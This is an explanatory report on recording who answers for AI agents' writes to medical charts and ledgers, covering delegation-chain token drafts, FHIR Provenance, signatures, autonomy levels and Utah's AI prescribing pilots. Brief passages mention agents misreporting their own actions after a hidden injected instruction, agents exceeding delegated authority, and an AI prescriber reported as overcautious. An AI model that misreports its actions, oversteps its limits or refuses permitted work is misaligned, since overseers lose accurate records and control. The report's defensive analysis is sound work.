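Checking the whole chain matters when an agent serves several people. Suppose the accrual agent also works for the company's treasury team, which lets it release payments. If the ledger checked only the agent's permissions, the agent could release a payment during Ms Lee's close. Checking the chain would block that payment, because Ms Lee's instruction didn't include releasing payments. In tests of the core of Tallam's design, permissions narrowed correctly in every trial and each decision took a few millionths of a second. Nobody has yet benchmarked the full system with live agents.

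Lists of permissions are easy to compare, but detailed policies may not be. A company might let one agent post "accruals under $50,000 for suppliers with three earlier bills" and let the next post "maintenance accruals similar to last quarter's". For some policy languages, no program can always determine whether one rule is narrower than another. In such cases Liu and colleagues let the receiving system rely on the authorisation server's signature, which restores some of the dependence on the server that the records were meant to reduce.

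### Other designs

McGuinness's draft addresses part of the same problem, mainly by trying to make names consistent. Two companies might each have an agent called "agent-7", so the draft pairs every agent's name with the organisation or system that assigned it. It also adds labels such as "user", "service" and "ai_agent". These could help enforce the proposed rule, since charting software could reject any token whose subject isn't labelled "user". The draft leaves signatures on individual hops to companion documents, including another IETF draft in which each agent signs its own participation.

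*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six profiles that combine two kinds of evidence with three levels of disclosure. In a "declared" chain the server vouches for the path, while in a "verified" chain each agent also signs a proof of its step. The token can disclose the whole path, part of it or only the current agent. Limited disclosure protects privacy and trade secrets, but if a chart received only the current agent's name, the rest of the path would have to be obtained elsewhere.

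Transaction tokens are short-lived and used inside one organisation's systems. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes keeping the subject and the first agent fixed throughout a job, while a separate claim identifies the current agent and counts the hops. When an agent starts work on a schedule, the agent itself is the subject and the token identifies no person. If Ms Lee's close began automatically on the last day of the month, the ledger could therefore receive a valid token that failed the proposed rule.

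*HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) describes Human Delegation Provenance (HDP), a scheme in which each chain of delegation starts with a person. A token records who gave the authorisation and what they asked for, and each agent then adds a hop to the chain. Each hop's signature covers all the earlier hops, so nobody can change an old hop without breaking every later signature. Any recipient can check the chain offline with the issuer's public key and the current session's identifier, which Dalugoda says takes under two milliseconds for ten hops. But in version 0.1 the issuer's key signs every hop, so a signature shows only that the issuer recorded the hop, which is little better than a server's list of nested names. HDP also records the limits a person set but does not enforce them.

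| Design | Earlier agents in the token | Who signs each hop | Person required at the start? | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation chain (Liu and colleagues) | All | Server, and preferably the agent | Yes | Draft, expires 8 December |
| Actor profile (McGuinness) | All, with type labels | Nobody, without a companion draft | No | April version expired 1 November |
| Actor chain (Prasad and colleagues) | All, some or none | Each agent, in verified profiles | No | Draft, expires 17 December |
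| Transaction tokens (Raut) | First and current agent, hop count, list of requesting programs | Nobody, though the token service signs the whole token | No | May version expired 23 November |
| HDP (Dalugoda) | All | Issuer, in version 0.1 | Yes | March version past its six-month limit |

The delegation-chain draft looks like the best fit for regulated records, if adopters treat its optional fields as required. It starts from a human's grant of authority, can show the limits at each hop, and is the only one of the five that specifies when an agent should stop and ask the user. Verified actor chains give stronger proof that each agent took part and would suit work that passes between companies that don't fully trust one another.

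*OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead lets an agent sign a token with narrower permissions for the next agent, without contacting the authorisation server at each handover. This avoids a delay and a point of failure, but the server would no longer be able to pause each handover.

### No agreed standard yet

This technology has only one finished standard so far, RFC 8693, and many proposals. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, lets anyone post a draft. A draft expires after six months unless its authors replace it, so an expired draft doesn't prove that work has stopped. All the drafts in the table come from individuals, and the IETF has endorsed none of them.

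The number of proposals is itself an obstacle. A participant at the OAuth working group's meeting on 1 June said he had counted 32 drafts on agents in six months, seven of them about delegation, according to IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026). He said "sub" and "act" were not enough to represent agents. Others complained that people were writing solutions before agreeing on the problem. The chair said existing working-group documents would take priority, and he wanted to see people willing to build and deploy any new ones.

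IETF (2026) lists slides from the group's July sessions that covered use cases for agents and a way to cluster the group's work, but no title matches any of the five designs. Outside the meetings, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), who also wrote the delegation-chain draft, published *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* in July. This new draft proposes a way to combine the earlier one with consent evidence and detailed policies, and it expires on 7 January 2027.

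In February 2026, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, part of the US standards agency NIST, published a concept paper for comment, proposing to demonstrate how organisations could apply existing identity standards, including OAuth, to AI agents. The centre's guides are voluntary, so the project would not by itself require a hospital or company to record a delegation chain.

### A valid chain can carry a wrong entry

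Suppose the clinic adopts the delegation-chain draft with every optional field. At 8.30 Dr Rao allows her assistant to update medication lists. At 9.03 the writing agent adds apixaban and leaves warfarin in place, so the patient's list now has two blood thinners. The chart accepts the entry because every signature is genuine, each delegation narrows the permissions, and the chain leads back to a licensed doctor who has the power to make the change.

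The credential worked correctly. It proves that Dr Rao gave authority and that the authority reached the writing agent intact, but it gives no evidence that she or anybody else read the list. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes a grant, which delegates part of a user's authority, from an approval, which explicitly confirms a sensitive operation. A chart that displayed "sub: dr.rao" as "entered by Dr Rao" would blur that distinction.

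A signature on a hop doesn't guarantee that the hop's description is accurate. Dalugoda concedes that a hostile instruction hidden in a document could lead a legitimate agent to record a genuine hop with a false summary of its actions. The protocol would accept the hop because the right key signed it.

A credential can come closer to proving approval if it is tied to the exact change. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called SUDP that links a user's approval to a standardised description of one operation. A separate program holds the password or key, and uses it only if the operation matches the description. If Dr Rao had approved "add apixaban, end warfarin", SUDP would have blocked an attempt to add apixaban without ending warfarin. Her approval still wouldn't show whether she had compared the list with the discharge summary first.

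## How can the record itself name the person who answers for it?

The token that carries Dr Rao's name to the chart may expire within minutes, but a doctor may want to know years later why her patient stopped taking warfarin. When the software writes an entry, it therefore has to save the accountable person's name, and the evidence for it, with that entry.

The record should hold evidence about the token rather than the token itself, because anyone who could read the record might copy the token and use it before it expired. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the identity company ChainIT, describes a payment credential that works once and lasts for seconds or minutes. In its design, the permanent record holds the credential's identifier or hash (a short fingerprint computed from data), its issuer, the approvals, the times and the outcome, but never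 a reusable credential or a private key.

They also record each change to an agent's authority as a new entry and leave the earlier entries in place. An auditor can then find out what authority the agent had when it wrote a record, even if the company has since withdrawn that authority.

### Provenance in FHIR

FHIR divides health data into units called resources, such as a patient, a test result or one medicine on a list. HL7, the standards body that publishes FHIR, has defined a resource called Provenance to describe how other resources came about. Its main parts, according to HL7's *Resource Provenance*, are:

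- "target", the entries that an activity created, changed or deleted, usually in one specific version
- "agent", each party that took part, with an optional type such as author or verifier
- "onBehalfOf", the party that an agent represented
- "entity", the inputs, such as source documents
- "signature", a digital signature on the target

In FHIR, an "agent" can be a person, an organisation or a device, so the word covers both Dr Rao and her software. Every Provenance record needs at least one target and one agent, but the only agent may be a device. The other parts in this list are optional.

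FHIR has a separate resource, AuditEvent, for access logs. The application that makes a change prepares the Provenance, and the application that receives the change often creates the AuditEvent. In the clinic, the writing agent's software would describe its own change, and the chart software would log the change it received. HL7 intends AuditEvent for security and privacy staff, not clinicians, and expects servers to reject edits to it. So a nurse who wants to know whom to ring needs the Provenance, and an investigator who doubts the Provenance can check it against the log. In a draft of FHIR's next release, HL7 recommends that every application involved in an event record it, so the investigator could have an entry from each of Dr Rao's three agents.

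If software saves a medication change but then fails to save its Provenance, the medication list contains an entry with no record of its origin. HL7 advises sending both in one transaction, so that they succeed or fail together. Software can also attach the Provenance to the request as a header, but servers may ignore the header. To keep out untraceable entries, a clinic would have to use the single transaction and make the chart reject any agent's change that arrived without Provenance.

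The history can also get lost when the record leaves the clinic. Because Provenance is a separate resource, a hospital that requests only the medication list may not receive it. *AI use transparency in healthcare* (2025), a blog post, suggests storing the Provenance inside the entry or asking the server to return both together.

### Can "onBehalfOf" hold a delegation chain?

The answer depends on the version of FHIR. In Release 4, HL7 defines "onBehalfOf" as the individual, device or organisation for whom the change was made. Since a device qualifies, the record can include Dr Rao's whole chain. The writing agent acts on behalf of the reconciliation agent, which acts on behalf of the assistant, which acts on behalf of her.

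In Release 5, HL7 redefines the field as the party that delegated authority and no longer allows a device in it. Each agent can have only one such party. The clinic could list all three agents as acting on behalf of Dr Rao, but the record would no longer show their order.

Release 5 is closer to the proposed rule in one respect, because it doesn't allow software to be recorded as the source of authority. It still allows an organisation or a care team, so the field need not identify a person. An HL7 profile for the US (a set of extra rules for a particular use) makes the field compulsory when a practitioner or device takes part, but requires it to contain an organisation. Under that profile, Dr Rao's agents would officially represent her clinic.

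### A label for AI involvement

HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR* is a draft guide to marking health data that AI has produced or changed. It requires only one mark, a label with the code AIAST, for "Artificial Intelligence asserted". Software must put the label on the whole entry even if AI changed only one field, and can add another label to that field. The label sits in the same place in every type of entry, so other programs can find it without a second search.

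The label doesn't show how much the AI contributed or whether a clinician reviewed the result. An entry that Dr Rao compared with the discharge summary would carry the same label as one nobody had opened. An earlier HL7 draft had extra codes for this information, but HL7 has since removed its experimental provenance codes.

The label also depends on the honesty of whoever built the software. HL7 treats the label as a declaration by the system that produced the entry, and the guide does not cover detecting undeclared AI.

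Further details belong in a Provenance record, which can identify the AI system and its version, the prompt, the patient data it received and any human reviewer. HL7 makes this record optional and warns that a missing record does not mean no AI was involved. Under the version HL7 put to a ballot in January 2026, a Provenance record must list an AI system among its agents but need not list a human. That version also leaves "onBehalfOf", the inputs and the signature optional.

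Several of the guide's examples include a person. In one, an AI system drafts an insurer's decision on a prior authorisation and a human reviewer at the insurer verifies it. That would partly answer Roberts and Kowalczyk's question about who is accountable for a denial, since the record would at least identify someone who had checked it. In another, which describes the guide's own list of device codes, HL7 names GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, as the author and John Moehrke, one of the guide's contributors, as the verifier. But in an older example of laboratory results that an AI extracted from a PDF, HL7 names the AI as the only agent.

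An entry can therefore fully comply with the guide without naming anyone. To meet the proposed rule, a hospital would have to make the Provenance record compulsory and require it to name a human.

The guide is also unfinished. At the time of the ballot, HL7 had published no official version. The newest text is a working copy that changes regularly, and HL7 describes it as "not an authorized publication". Its introduction still contains the placeholder "Plain Language Summary goes here". HL7 classes the guide as for trial use. The guide supports only data in FHIR, although many health systems still exchange data in HL7's older formats.

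### A Provenance record for Dr Rao's patient

Suppose the agents make the medication change correctly at 9.03 and Dr Rao has not yet looked at it. A Release 4 record could read as follows, with the addresses of the code lists left out:

```
{
  "resourceType": "Provenance",
  "target": [
    { "reference": "MedicationStatement/apixaban/_history/1" },
    { "reference": "MedicationStatement/warfarin/_history/4" }
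  ],
  "recorded": "2026-12-01T09:03:00-05:00",
  "policy": ["urn:clinic:medication-list-policy-3"],
  "reason": [{ "coding": [{ "code": "AIAST" }] }],
  "agent": [
    {
      "type": { "coding": [{ "code": "performer" }] },
      "who": { "reference": "Device/writing-agent" },
      "onBehalfOf": { "reference": "Device/reconciliation-agent" }
    },
    {
      "type": { "coding": [{ "code": "author" }] },
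      "who": { "reference": "Device/reconciliation-agent" },
      "onBehalfOf": { "reference": "Device/assistant-agent" }
    },
    {
      "who": { "reference": "Device/assistant-agent" },
      "onBehalfOf": { "reference": "Practitioner/dr-rao" }
    }
  ],
  "entity": [
    { "role": "source",
      "what": { "reference": "DocumentReference/discharge-summary" } },
    { "role": "revision",
      "what": { "reference": "MedicationStatement/warfarin/_history/3" } },
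    { "role": "derivation",
      "what": { "reference": "DocumentReference/rao-request" } },
    { "role": "source",
      "what": { "reference": "DocumentReference/delegation-chain" } }
  ]
}
```

The two targets are the new apixaban entry and version 4 of the warfarin entry, which marks the drug as stopped. The inputs include the previous version of the warfarin entry (version 3), the discharge summary, Dr Rao's request and a saved copy of the delegation chain that contains no usable token. FHIR has no dedicated field for the chain, so storing it as a document is a workaround.

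Each "Device" reference points to a description of the software, including its version. That description will change when the vendor updates the model, so the clinic should reference the version of the description that was current at 9.03. HL7 requires references to specify the version wherever it matters which one was involved.

The record doesn't list a verifier because nobody has checked the change. If Dr Rao reads it at 9.40 and agrees, the clinic should save another Provenance record that points to the same two targets and names her as verifier. HL7 recommends a separate record for each activity, but its fullest example puts the AI author and the human verifier in one record with a single time, so a reader can't tell whether the person reviewed the data before or after it entered the chart. Two records would show that the list went unreviewed for 37 minutes, which matters if a nurse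 gave a dose at 9.20.

FHIR's "legal" code is the closest match to the proposed rule, because it identifies a person who has authenticated the content and accepted legal responsibility for it. "onBehalfOf" and "verifier" may not identify the accountable person, since Dr Rao may have asked for the update without agreeing to answer for it, and a pharmacist may have checked it on her behalf. Yet in its fullest example, HL7 gives the clinician only the roles of verifier and author of the prompt. A clinic would have to decide for itself when to use the "legal" code and make sure that its software never applies it automatically.

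### The same information for Ms Lee's journal entry

Accounting software usually stores which user entered a journal entry and which user approved it. If the accrual agent posts through a service account (a login that belongs to software), the first of those fields identifies a program and nothing links the program to Ms Lee. The company would need to add fields like these:

| Field | Value for the $48,200 accrual | FHIR counterpart |
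|---|---|---|
| Entry | Maintenance expense and matching liability, version 1 | "target" |
| Preparer | Accrual agent | "agent", as author |
| Acting for | Orchestrating agent, then Ms Lee | "onBehalfOf" |
| Approver | None | "agent", as verifier |
| Accountable person | Whoever the company has named and has agreed to it | "agent", as legal |
| Model version | The version and settings in use at posting | Versioned "Device" |
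| Source documents | Bills for $47,900, $48,300 and $48,400 | "entity" |
| Chain reference | Identifier and hash of the saved delegation chain | "entity" |
| Signature | None until someone approves the entry | "signature" |

If nobody approved an entry, its approver field should contain the word "none" rather than a blank. An auditor who finds a blank can't tell whether nobody approved the entry or the software failed to save the name.

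The source documents would probably help the auditor most. They show that the agent had three old bills and nothing about the current month, which explains the error better than a name would. The model version, which COSO also wants companies to keep, would let the company search for every accrual an updated model had prepared.

When the bill for $24,100 arrives, the correction needs its own preparer, approver and sources, and a link to the original entry. Blackburn and colleagues handle returned and disputed payments this way, leaving the sealed record of the original payment unaltered and adding a supplementary record that refers to it.

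### Signatures that break when the entry changes

A name in a field is weak evidence by itself, because anyone who can edit the entry may be able to edit the name. A digital signature makes a later change detectable. Suppose the accounting manager rings the plant and approves a corrected accrual of $24,100. The software computes a hash of the entry and signs it with the manager's private key:

h = H(entry)

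s = Sign(private key, h)

To check the approval later, an auditor computes the hash of the current entry and uses the manager's public key to test the signature s against it. If someone has changed $24,100 to $42,100, the hash will be different and the test will fail. The signature can't prevent the edit, but it stops the manager's approval from covering the new amount. Part 11 already requires a firm link between a signature and its record, and a hash is one way to provide it.

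The company needs strict rules about format because "$24,100" and "24100.00" are the same amount of money but produce different hashes. Blackburn and colleagues would standardize the names and order of the fields and how the software writes numbers, dates and missing values. They mention RFC 8785, an internet specification for writing JSON data in one consistent form.

The signature protects only what goes into the hash. If the company left the supplier's name out of the hash, somebody could move the expense to another supplier and the signature would still be valid. A safer hash for an accrual would cover the accounts, amount, currency, supplier, period, preparer and model version, and a hash of each source document so that nobody could swap the bills unnoticed.

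A valid signature shows that somebody used the manager's key. It identifies the manager only if no agent can use that key, which is why the DEA requires two proofs of identity each time a doctor signs a controlled-drug prescription.

People also can't read hashes, so the manager reads a screen and trusts the software to sign what the screen displays. Security researchers call this the "what you see is what you sign" problem. If faulty software showed $24,100 but hashed an entry for $42,100, the signature would be valid for an entry the manager had never seen. A second program that displays the entry independently would reduce this risk.

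Signatures can also become harder to verify or less reliable over time. An auditor needs the manager's old public key, so the company must keep it after the manager leaves. The signing method may also become unsafe while the record is still needed. Researchers broke SHA-1, once a standard hash function, in 2017. For long-lived records, the company may have to add a new signature using a stronger method while the old one is still reliable.

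### Tying authority to one transaction

Blackburn and colleagues use a hash to connect each payment to the authority behind it. In their example, a company lets its finance director, Jane, approve payments of up to $100,000, though payments above $25,000 need a second approver. Jane in turn lets a purchasing agent pay approved cloud suppliers up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. The agent then proposes to pay a $3,800 invoice.

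1. It writes the payer, payee, bank account, amount and other details in a fixed format and computes their hash.
2. It checks that the authority behind the agent is still current and that the payment is within the agent's limits.
3. It reserves $3,800 of the monthly allowance.
4. It issues a single-use credential that is good only for that hash.
5. The software that connects to the bank computes the hash again from the actual payment instruction, and sends the payment only if the two match.
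6. The system saves a permanent record of each step.

Nobody reviews the $3,800 payment, so its authority comes from Jane's standing delegation. A $50,000 payment to a new supplier needs case-specific approval from Jane and a second person, who must both approve the same hash. If someone changes the supplier's bank account after Jane approves, her approval no longer applies. Her approval of one large payment doesn't raise the agent's limits. A batch approval counts only if it covers the hash of each payment in the batch.

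Reserving the money prevents overspending that a signature can't. If $5,000 of the monthly allowance remains and the agent submits two $4,000 payments at the same moment, a system that only compares each payment with the balance might allow both. Reserving $4,000 for one payment leaves too little for the other, so only one goes through.

This design would give an auditor more than a delegation chain alone, because the permanent record links a named person to the limits they set and the exact transaction. But the white paper describes an architecture and reports no tests, and ChainIT has a commercial interest in the product. Blackburn and colleagues concede that their protocol can't stop an authorised person from being deceived, or approvers from colluding. It also can't stop an attacker who takes over a legitimate agent that can still use its key. If the $3,800 invoice were fraudulent but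 came from an approved supplier's account, the record of the payment could still show nothing wrong.

Their examples are payments, but a ledger could treat a journal entry the same way. If Ms Lee's company let the accrual agent post entries up to $50,000, the $48,200 entry would go through and the record would show her standing delegation. If the limit were $25,000, the accounting manager would have to approve the exact entry before the ledger accepted it.

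Signed payment mandates serve a similar purpose when an agent buys from another company. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, according to Blackburn and colleagues, a signed mandate expresses the user's authorisation, and a hash ties it to the contents of the transaction. Google described two main kinds of mandate when it introduced the protocol in September 2025. A cart mandate is a case-specific approval that the user signs after seeing the exact items and price. An intent mandate is a standing delegation that the user signs beforehand, so that the agent can buy later within set conditions. Other researchers have since added a check that lets each mandate work only once, because an attacker might otherwise reuse a valid one.

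If an agent at Ms Lee's company ordered a repair under such a mandate, the ledger entry could cite the mandate as a source document. The seller or its payment provider would probably hold a copy, so the company couldn't change its own without risking detection. An accrual involves no outside party who would hold a copy, so somebody who controlled both the ledger and the signing keys could change the $48,200, sign the entry again and leave no trace of the edit. The company could guard against this by sending each day's hashes to its outside auditor, who could later use them to check whether any entry had changed.

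## Which person should be named, and must that person approve every write?

A signature can protect the accountable person's name in a chart or ledger, but the software will accept whatever name the organisation supplies. The person who asked for the work is the easiest to name because the delegation chain already starts with her, but she isn't always the best person to answer for the result.

### Four candidates

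Who should be named depends on how much each person knows about the case, whether they can stop the agent, and what they could explain a year later.

In the clinic, Dr Rao asked for the update and is also in charge of the patient's care, so two of the candidates are the same person. If a receptionist had typed the request after the patient phoned, they would be different people, and the receptionist could confirm the call but not judge which blood thinner the patient needs. In the company, Ms Lee started the close, but her accounting manager deals with accruals and could ring the plant.

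The owner of the deployed agent would be the clinic's systems manager or the company's systems accountant. That person could switch the agent off for everyone and find out which version ran, but would not know whether this patient should take warfarin or whether the maintenance firm had done its usual work.

A senior executive, such as the clinic's medical director or the company's finance chief, can order the agent shut down and controls the budget for checking its work. But the same executive's name would appear on every entry, so it wouldn't help a nurse find someone who knows the patient.

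| Candidate | In the clinic | In the company | Knows the case? | Can stop the agent? | Could explain later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User who asked | Dr Rao, or a receptionist | Ms Lee | Sometimes | Only for their own request | What they asked for |
| Professional in charge | Dr Rao | Accounting manager | Yes, or can find out | Only if they see the entry first | Whether the entry was right |
| Agent's owner | Systems manager | Systems accountant | No | Yes | The version, settings and tests |
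| Senior executive | Medical director | Finance chief | No | Yes, by giving an order | Policy and staffing |

For entries that rest on judgement, the professional in charge seems the best choice, because the other three could not say whether the entry was right. The record should also name the agent's owner in a separate field. Naming two people brings back some of the risk that each will blame the other. The organisation can reduce that risk by deciding beforehand that the professional is contacted first and corrects the entry, while the owner investigates if the agent did something unexpected given its test results.

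The drawback of naming the professional is their limited power to stop the agent. Dr Rao can stop a bad entry only if the agent shows it to her before writing it, so whom to name depends partly on whether that person must approve each write.

### Five levels of clinical autonomy

Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, published a scale for this in the Journal of Medical Internet Research (JMIR) on 24 November. It has five levels:

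- A0, informational support: the AI supplies information.
- A1, advisory decision support: it recommends something.
- A2, human-confirmed execution: it prepares an action that software could carry out, and a person authorises that action before release.
- A3, bounded delegated action: it acts within set limits without a person authorising each case at the time.
- A4, adaptive autonomous management: it manages care over time and adapts as it goes.

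A level applies to one kind of action within one workflow, not to a whole product. The same writing agent could be at A2 when it stops a patient's blood thinner and at A3 when it corrects a pharmacy's phone number.

At A2, the authorisation must be explicit, informed and specific to the case. Dr Rao's request was explicit and concerned one patient, but it wasn't informed, because she had not seen what the agents would write. Her agents therefore worked at A3, although she might have thought she was giving an instruction about a single case. Ms Lee's accrual agent also worked at A3, and her instruction was clearly not an approval of the $48,200.

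Moving from A2 to A3 changes what the accountable person has judged. At A2, Dr Rao has checked the new list against the discharge summary and agreed with it. At A3, she or someone else at the clinic has only decided that agents can safely make changes of this kind. That is a judgement about the agent, and its owner or a committee may be better qualified than Dr Rao to make it.

The case for staying at A2 is that somebody who knows the patient sees the content before anyone relies on it. A3's main advantage is that it saves time. If agents at a group of clinics change 600 medication entries a day and a proper check takes two minutes, checking them all would take 20 hours of clinicians' time a day. The clinics would have to hire more people, give up the agents or let staff check less carefully.

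Liu and Liu would require organisations to justify a move to A3 with two documents. An "automation scope of practice" records what the AI may do and under what conditions, much as a scope of practice does for a nurse. An "autonomy safety case" sets out the evidence from that deployment and the remaining risks. If the supporting conditions no longer hold, the organisation withholds the action, moves it down a level or suspends it. They stress that greater autonomy is optional and that A1 or A2 may remain the right level.

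The scale is a proposal, and its examples show how to classify systems, not that any of them is safe. Liu and Liu call for independent studies of whether different people would assign the same level, how much work the scheme creates and whether it improves care. Dr Rao's request is a good test of agreement because a hurried manager could easily class it as A2.

### Standing orders, scribes and trainees

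Medicine already has human versions of both arrangements. In the human version of A2, a scribe types the note while the doctor examines the patient, and the doctor then reads and signs it. The doctor is clearly accountable because the scribe makes no clinical decision. The DEA's rule on controlled drugs treats the person who prepares a prescription much like a scribe.

A standing order, which lets a nurse act on criteria that a doctor has approved, is closer to A3. The doctor is responsible for the criteria and the nurse for applying them. When an agent replaces the nurse, the organisation has to assign the nurse's responsibility to someone else. The agent's owner is the natural choice if the agent misapplied clear criteria, and the doctor if the criteria were wrong.

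Trainee doctors often act before a senior doctor countersigns their notes. A resident may start a drug at night and discuss it with the senior doctor in the morning. Medicare's payment rules also let residents in some primary care clinics handle simpler visits without the teaching physician in the room, but only after more than six months of training. The teaching physician may direct no more than four residents at a time and must review each case during the visit or immediately afterwards.

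Unlike agents, residents also have qualifications and careers to lose. The limit of four residents per supervisor may be the more useful part of the precedent. One agent can do the work of hundreds of residents, so an equivalent limit would have to cap entries per supervisor.

Zhai (2026), in *From digital servitude to AI residents*, proposes an "AI Resident" that prepares low-risk, protocol-based work, with links to its sources, for a clinician to review. That sounds more like a scribe than a resident, because a resident may treat a patient before anyone reviews the decision. Zhai would also deliberately slow clinicians down at high-risk steps, which is the opposite of one-click approval.

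### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is testing the move from A2 to A3 on real prescriptions. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can sign "regulatory mitigation" agreements, which relax a state rule for one company for up to 12 months at a time. The agency that enforces the rule must also sign. Doctronic and Legion Health have agreements that let AI renew prescriptions, and Nolla Health's AI can issue new ones for acne.

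Doctronic's AI checks the patient's identity, examines a photograph of the old label or bottle, searches a national database for a more recent prescription, and asks about side effects, other drugs and recent illness. If everything fits the guidelines, it sends the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It passes conflicting or complex cases to a doctor. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, bars the AI from starting a drug, changing a treatment plan or handling controlled substances.

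The agreement's list of permitted drugs includes apixaban, so Doctronic's AI could renew the apixaban that Dr Rao's patient takes. But it could not make the switch from warfarin to apixaban that Dr Rao's agents recorded.

All three companies begin with a doctor or other clinician reviewing every case before the pharmacy receives it.

| Company | Reviewed before issue | Every case reviewed afterwards | Later checks |
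|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients, under the original agreement | Next 1,000 patients | 5 to 10 percent each month |
| Legion Health | First 250 requests, with more than 98 percent agreement | Next 1,000, with 99 percent agreement | Samples, and audits after incidents |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | A stage of 500 patients | A weekly sample |

Legion's figures come from TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*, and Nolla's come from ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Nolla's pilot is due to end on 5 October 2027. Its AI treats only adults, chooses from an approved list of creams and gels, and must refuse or refer severe cases.

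The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes stricter stages for pilots like Nolla's. At first, two independent doctors must approve each prescription. To apply for the next stage, the company needs at least 95 percent agreement and no missed "hard stops", such as pregnancy, across hundreds of cases. Doctors then review cases weekly, and later audit at least 10 percent of them each month. The two accounts differ on how many doctors review each case and how often, which matters for judging the evidence the pilot will produce.

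Doctronic's pilot has had the most scrutiny. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state medical board wrote to the officials in charge. The officials answered the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). According to KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?*, the board wanted the pilot suspended and said the state should have consulted it first. The department declined to suspend it. At that time a doctor was still reviewing every renewal before it went out.

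In slides prepared for the board, the State of Utah reported that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another, the AI tended to be overcautious, and most disagreements carried mild risk. These results are encouraging, but they come from the stage when doctors could still stop a bad renewal, and the state had only just started an outside evaluation.

Doctronic originally needed 250 cases in total to leave the first stage, but the state now requires 250 in each group of drugs. With more than 170 drugs on the list, the original 250 cases would have averaged fewer than two per drug, so the AI could have been allowed to renew blood thinners based mainly on good performance with allergy tablets.

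### What 100 clean prescriptions can show

Suppose doctors find no serious errors in Nolla's first 100 prescriptions, counting one per patient. The true error rate could still be above zero. If the AI makes a serious error with probability p each time, independently, the chance of n clean prescriptions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent:

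(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Prescriptions with no serious error | Upper 95% bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |

A hundred prescriptions without a serious error are therefore compatible with an error rate as high as about 3 percent, and 500 with about 0.6 percent. If Nolla's stage of 500 patients comes on top of the first 100, the upper bound falls to 0.5 percent. At 0.6 percent, 10,000 later prescriptions could include 60 serious errors. That may be acceptable for acne cream, where a serious error is unlikely to cause grave harm, but it would not be for apixaban.

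These bounds assume that the reviewing doctors notice every serious error, that later patients resemble the early ones and that nobody changes the model.

The companies' actual thresholds also measure agreement rather than harm. Legion can pass its first stage with four disagreements in 250 cases, which is 98.4 percent agreement. A missed drug interaction lowers that rate only as much as a harmless disagreement about whether to renew for 30 days or 90, so Utah's separate requirement of no missed hard stops is valuable.

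Sampling is good at finding common problems but slow to find rare ones. If one prescription in 200 contains a serious error and a doctor checks 20 a week, the chance of finding at least one in a given week is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 10 percent. The company would typically wait several weeks for its first warning.

### Whose name is on a Utah prescription?

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, every prescription is issued under the licence of a doctor who serves as "prescriber of record". The doctor approves it either directly or through a protocol that doctors have set for the AI. The office says this makes a practitioner accountable for every order. Companies must also carry malpractice insurance for AI or self-insure, and may not broadly disclaim liability in their terms of use.

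Utah has chosen a professional, but this doctor works for the AI's operator and may never have met the patient. Once the AI issues prescriptions by itself, the doctor knows no more about a case than the AI's owner would.

Doctronic's agreement also shields that doctor from discipline. The state licensing division agrees not to enforce its rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a provider whose only role in a renewal is to be the named prescriber. The protection covers only a provider who "does not interact directly with a patient or other health care provider". Read literally, this condition would deny protection to a doctor who phoned a patient to check a doubtful renewal. In its answers to the public, the office says that licensing standards for responsible professionals are untouched. That is hard to reconcile with the non-enforcement clause, and the office does not list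 the clause's removal among the changes to the agreement.

Patients can still sue the doctor and the company. But the named person has little reason to check if their licence is not at risk and doing nothing protects them best. According to TechRepublic, a March analysis in JAMA Health Forum found that the pilot had meaningful safeguards but left questions about accountability unresolved.

On 24 November the office published draft legislation for the state's 2027 session that takes a different approach. The draft has no bill number yet and is open to comment. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes three classes of clinical AI. An assistive system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides. A directive system follows a pre-approved written protocol and acts before any provider has looked at the case. An integrated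 autonomous system can make a diagnosis, choose a treatment or issue a prescription without meaningful review. The draft would let companies run directive and autonomous systems only under an agreement with the state.

Meaningful review means that a licensed provider evaluates the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches them, and can change or reject it. The draft excludes five practices:

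- checking only a sample
- reviewing an output that the patient has already received
- confirming only that the software worked or the paperwork is filled in
- treating a clinician's silence as approval
- giving the clinician too many outputs, or too little time or information, to judge the one on screen

Nolla's later stages would fail this test because doctors check afterwards or by sampling. Dr Rao's signature on Friday afternoon for a list that the agents changed on Tuesday would also fail. If her clinic were in Utah and the change counted as a clinical action, the clinic would have to show her the list first or seek an agreement with the state.

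Under the draft, responsibility depends on whether a clinician approves the AI's output before it is acted on. At A2, the clinician does and is responsible, but would have presumptive protection from a malpractice claim over a wrong output unless a reasonable provider would have caught the error. At A3, the system acts before any review, and whoever controls it would be liable as a healthcare provider. That includes the developer and anyone with the practical ability to configure or disable the system, and a patient could recover the full amount from any of them. This seems fairer than naming a doctor who never saw the work.

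However, it doesn't help a nurse who wants to know whom to call, because the party in control may be a software company. The draft comes closer to helping her by requiring hospitals to write down who must review each tool's output and who is told when the tool fails, though this still provides names for each tool rather than for each entry.

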